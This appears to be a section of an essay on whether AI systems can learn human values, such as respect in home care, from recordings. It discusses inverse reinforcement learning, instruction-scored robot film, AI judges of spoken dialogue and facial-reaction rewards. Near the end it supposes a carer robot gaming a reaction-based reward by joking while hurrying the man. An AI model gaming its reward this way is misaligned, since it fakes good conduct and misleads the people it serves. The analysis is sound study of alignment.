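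### Whether scale would be enough

V-JEPA was not taught physics, but it learned that objects persist because this helps it predict video. Optimists can argue that models could learn about people's feelings in the same way, since feelings also help to predict video. A man who feels hurried may pull his arm away, so encoding the signs that come before can help a model predict his movements. Larger models also do better on several relevant tests. V-JEPA 2 had the correct next action among its top five predictions 32.7% of the time with 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 38.0% with a billion. In the study by Mathur and colleagues, the smallest models in two open families scored about 20% lower than the largest.

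Models' physical understanding is itself patchy, which weakens the comparison with physics. On IntPhys 2, Su and colleagues found no benefit from thousands of times more video, and suggest that models may also need data about their own actions. The gains in social understanding came from models that contain language models. One nine-billion-parameter model scored lower than its eight-billion-parameter relative, which used a different language model. Larger language models have more knowledge of people from text, so these gains do not show what more video would achieve.

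Later frames can also test a prediction about physics more fully than a judgment about conduct. When a ball rolls behind a screen, the film soon shows whether it comes out, and balls behave the same way in every house. When the carer looks out of the window, the next frame shows whether the man turns to her, but the film may never show whether he felt respected. More film would help a model learn the visible consequences of conduct, including some that nobody has described, but it would help much less where the same footage could show tact in one household and neglect in another.

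To test the optimistic view fairly, researchers could train video models of several sizes, without any language model, on films that nobody had selected by keyword. They would then ask the people in a separate set of films how they had felt, and check how well each model's embeddings predicted the answers. These answers would still be words or scores, but they would come from the people filmed rather than from strangers watching them.

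## How a recording of conduct acquires a verdict on what was good

A video model trained on film of ten thousand home visits could pick up every pause and glance, but it would learn from hurried carers as readily as from patient ones, as would a speech model trained on recordings of visits. A recording only shows what people did, so training a model towards values also requires a verdict on whether what they did was good.

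The developer may codify the evidence by turning the film into words, labels or scores before the model learns from it. The developer may also codify the objective by using words, labels, scores or a rule to set what the model should count as good. Training on raw film avoids codifying the evidence, but it could avoid codifying the objective only if the film already contained a verdict on what was good.

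### Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer a verdict on what was good from the behaviour itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method starts from recorded behaviour and searches for the reward function that the person seems to have been pursuing, so nobody has to label the recording. The idea resembles revealed preference, the economic theory that people's choices show what they want. Smart and colleagues criticize alignment research for adopting that theory without considering alternatives, and found that 87% of the 94 papers they reviewed relied on maximizing utility in some form.

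The usual version of the method assumes that people mostly choose what they value more, with some random error. Suppose that a carer can stay to chat after dressing a client or leave at once:

P(she stays to chat) = 1 / (1 + e^(c − v))

Here v is how much she values the conversation and c is how much she minds the delay. On film, she stays 10% of the time, so v − c is −2.2. If she doesn't mind the delay, c is 0 and v is −2.2, which means she would rather not talk to her clients. But if she has six more visits to make and c is 5, then v is 2.8 and she values the conversation a good deal.

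More film can settle this question. On a Sunday with no other visits, c is zero, so she can be expected to stay 94% of the time if v is 2.8 and 10% if v is −2.2.

Now suppose she leaves just as quickly on Sunday. She may not value conversation, or years of crowded rounds may have given her a habit of hurrying that she regrets. If the habit counts against chatting by 5 points on every visit and v is 2.8, she would again stay 10% of the time. We can infer from the film only the difference between how much she likes conversation and how strong her habit is, and another year of filming would not separate the two if the habit were always present.

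### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of her biases and habits. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that would produce that behaviour whatever the person wanted. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the behaviour perfectly, so more accurate recordings would not resolve the ambiguity.

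Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. They showed that three absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to the carer, these are:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since all outcomes are equal to her | She does what the film shows regardless |
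| Exactly the actions she takes | She always picks the action she wants most at that moment |
| The opposite of the actions she takes | She always picks the action she wants least |

Each of these programs only has to describe her behaviour and add a line or two. A believable account, such as "she values conversation but hurries out of habit", also has to specify how strong the habit is and when it operates, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this difference in length but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

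Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. "She wants the man to feel respected and acts accordingly" is about as short as "She wants him to feel slighted and always acts against her own wishes." Both descriptions fit the film, but a robot that learned the second and adopted the goal it attributes to her would try to make him feel slighted.

People infer each other's wishes from conduct all the time and often agree, so the theorem does not show that inferring values this way is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they cannot have learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them plus enough data would be sufficient to infer values. One might be that someone who apologizes for leaving early would have liked to stay. They compare the need for such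 assumptions to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is alone.

A developer who writes such an assumption into a program has codified part of the objective. A language model could instead supply an assumption it learned from text, but the text's reporting bias would then affect the verdict. The choice of assumptions also matters. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Some viewers might attribute the carer's early exit to her character and others to her schedule.

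### Scoring film against an instruction

Robot developers now commonly supply the verdict in words. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to score a video of a robot against a written instruction, from 1 ("no success") to 5 ("perfect completion"). The scores measure progress on physical tasks, which is a stand-in for values.

Most existing films show robots succeeding, so the researchers created failures by changing the instruction or cutting successful films short. A film of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 for that task, partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and a 1 if the instruction is to clean the pot. Without these added failures, the smaller of the two models was off by an average of 1.45 points instead of 0.85.

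In the pepper example, changing the instruction lowers the same film's score from 5 to 1, so the instruction determines what counts as good. Words also entered earlier, when one model wrote a detailed description of each film and language models used that text to produce the altered instructions. Lee and colleagues' model receives the film itself, but it learned partly from labels that depended on a description.

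The researchers then used the larger model's scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials each.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward's score | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's score | 10% | 45% |
| A person marking success or failure | 75% | 90% |

The scores clearly helped, though the person's marks helped more on both tasks. With so few trials, chance could explain that difference. Robometer, a similar model, also takes an instruction and a video as input. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses it as the upper bound when comparing other rewards.

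The instruction would determine whether the carer's eight-second pause counted as a delay or as good care, much as a coding scheme does for annotators. If the instruction were only "Button his shirt", the pause would not affect the grade, because Lee and colleagues' rubric grades the final state.

A better instruction would have to anticipate the situation. Arzberger and colleagues point out that the same value calls for different actions in different settings. In lending, concern for the worst-off may mean avoiding loans that people can't repay, while in medicine it may mean avoiding missed diagnoses. Respect likewise calls for waiting while someone struggles with a button, but not when someone falls.

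### What an AI judge of spoken conversation receives

Spoken dialogue seems better for judging manner, since the recording includes pauses and tone. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) further trained Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, using its conversations with the public. But most of the verdicts came from an AI judge, Mistral Large 2, which had transcripts but no audio.

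The process had five steps:

1. Whisper transcribed the user's speech with a time for each word, and the researchers discarded the user's audio for privacy.
2. The judge scored each of Moshi's replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, safety, accuracy, following instructions, tone, interruption and unresponsiveness.
3. For a reply with a serious fault, the judge wrote a better one or the researchers corrected its timing.
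4. A speech synthesizer recreated the user's side of the conversation from the transcript and spoke any new replies.
5. Training raised the probability of the better reply relative to the original.

The judge had to assess tone from words alone. Its instructions defined good tone as lively and engaging, not lazy or tired, which a transcript can show only in part. The judge was also instructed to ignore users' requests for whispering or a particular tone of voice. The transcript preserved timing better because it had timestamps, but the judge could not always interpret these reliably, so a program also checked for interruptions and long silences.

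The remaining steps also relied mainly on text. The researchers trained on the probabilities of Moshi's written words rather than its sounds, because including the sounds made training unstable and lowered scores on factual questions. When people later rated new conversations, they also read transcripts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may under-represent how the speech sounded.

The training still worked by the measures they chose. Average accuracy on factual questions rose from 36.1% to 39.2%, and the average safety score rose from 70.9% to 77.8%. But a codified objective can also change behaviour a great deal. When the researchers trained only on cases in which Moshi had stayed silent too long, a measure of how long it kept talking rose from 20.8 words to 88.5. Using fewer such cases in the final version brought the figure down to 51.4. A rule that treats long silences as faults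 suits a voice assistant, but in home care it could train a model not to pause when a carer would.

Other developers have replaced the judge or let part of the verdict depend on sound. *ASPIRin* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces each moment to speech or silence and uses fixed rules to reward the model for responding promptly without interrupting. This requires no description of the conversation, but someone has to write the rules. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses about 300 hours of real telephone calls. For each candidate reply, a model produced ten spoken versions, and a program compared their emotion with that of the caller's recorded speech. This keeps some of the information in the caller's voice, but it assumes that the caller's delivery was right, so a curt answer in the original call would become the standard.

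### Recordings contain reactions

The best reply is that recordings contain verdicts of their own, because the people in them thank each other, wince, go quiet, repeat themselves or leave. If an old man relaxes when his carer looks out of the window, his reaction may show that she did well, without anyone having to write a rubric. He would also be a better-informed judge than a rater who has never met him.

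Wu and colleagues noted that their users expressed satisfaction and dissatisfaction in both words and sound. Yet they discarded the sound and told the judge to assess each reply in relation to what came before it, so the judge was not told to treat the user's next reaction as the verdict. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does use the user's next message. This message may show that an answer was wrong or unwelcome, and a language model that reads it can often improve its answer. The method then trains the model on its own improved behaviour, which is called self-distillation, so that it behaves that way without the follow-up. The verdict comes from the user instead of a judge, but only when the user types it.

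Facial reactions require no typing. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi gained 6 points for collecting a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the score, so they had reason to care, but the researchers did not tell them that a machine would learn from their faces.

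The six researchers tested how much the faces revealed by watching the films alongside the taxi's movements, with the objects disguised, and trying to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. Their average rank correlation with the true order was 0.21, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of them got 78% right, the only result clearly better than chance, and the worst got 41%. The faces therefore contained some information about what the viewers wanted, but most of the researchers were poor at extracting it.

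Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the points from the viewers' faces. They report that the network could rank the objects from recorded reactions, improve the taxi's behaviour from live ones, and help evaluate a robot that sorted cans for recycling. It could transfer to the sorting task because its input did not include the state of the game.

More recent work uses signals that people can't easily hide. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a program decoded people's brain responses to a simulated robot arm and used them as the reward for training the arm. The arm learned to move objects around obstacles much better than with a reward for the finished task alone, and about as well as with a detailed reward at every step. Because the task had a clear right answer, reactions to the arm's errors were easier to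 interpret than reactions to tactlessness would be.

### Where reactions mislead

Politeness makes thanks weak evidence that a visit was good. Suppose the old man likes half of his visits, and thanks the carer after 95% of the visits he likes and 85% of the ones he dislikes. He then liked only 53% of the visits that ended with thanks. A missing thank-you is better evidence, since he disliked 75% of the visits that ended without one, but only one visit in ten ends that way. Training a model to count thanks as approval would lead it to misclassify 85% of the visits he disliked as good.

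The man also has reasons to keep quiet. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) cites research showing that conversation favours letting speakers correct themselves over having others correct them. He also depends on the carer to come back tomorrow and help him dress, so he can't walk out the way a chatbot user can close the window on an answer they dislike. Cui and colleagues mention earlier systems that treated a lack of explicit feedback as feedback. Such a system could easily treat his silence as a sign that he is content, when he may be quiet because he needs the help.

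The same smile may also express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, as Cui and colleagues note. Conventions differ between languages too. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) reports that a Japanese version of Moshi learned to overlap with the other speaker more than the original did, and describes this as specific to Japanese. Wu and colleagues' judge treated talking over the user as a fault, so training on their criteria might remove overlap that is ordinary when listening in Japanese.

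The developer must therefore decide which reactions count and what they mean. A wince might come from the carer's impatience or a sore shoulder. The man's son, watching from the door, may sigh because the dressing takes so long, while his father is content. The developer has to decide whose reaction matters more, and how soon after an event it must come. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed did not refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow, and collecting reactions automatically would not settle whose values those should be.

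In the taxi experiment, the researchers settled these matters by setting the points themselves and paying viewers according to them. This gave the network correct answers from which to learn what faces mean. Respect in the old man's bedroom has no equivalent score. The taxi experiment also used software to reduce each face to head movements and a fixed list of facial muscle movements before the network received it, so a hand pulled back or a sigh would have been missing.

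A model rewarded for people's reactions can also learn to produce those reactions without the good conduct. A carer robot trained to make the man smile might tell jokes while it hurried him, much as the robot hand only appeared to grasp the object.

Even so, reactions can partly replace stated verdicts. A developer could ask the man how he felt after each of twenty visits, train a model to connect his answers with his reactions, and then use the model to infer how he felt from his reactions on hundreds of later visits. Cui and colleagues expect models trained on particular people to work better than a single model for everyone. The man would still occasionally have to put a verdict into words or scores, but he would not have to explain it.

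### What each method avoids

| Method | Does it codify the evidence? | Does it codify the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting or imitating recorded conduct | No | Only by choosing whose conduct to record |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from action logs | Very little | As assumptions about how people plan |
| Unexplained choices between clips | No | As a label for each choice |
| Scoring film against an instruction | Partly, in the descriptions used to make training labels | As an instruction and a rubric |
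| An AI judge of spoken dialogue | As timestamped transcripts | As seven written criteria |
| Fixed rules for conversational timing | As speech or silence | As a rule |
| Users' follow-up messages | No further, since the conversation is already text | In the user's own words |
| Facial reactions | As measurements of listed movements | As points in the training task |

Codifying the objective can do less damage than codifying the evidence. If written notes leave out the carer's pause, it is permanently lost, but if the man watches a film of the visit and marks it "good", the pause is still in the film. From enough of these verdicts, a model could learn that he prefers carers who wait, even though no one has mentioned waiting.

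A written rubric restricts this kind of learning, because a judge who follows it gives credit only for what its author thought to include. Unexplained verdicts restrict it less, but the model can then respond to irrelevant details, such as morning light if the patient carers happen to visit in the mornings. To catch that mistake, someone has to vary the time of day but not the conduct, and check whether the model's preference changes.
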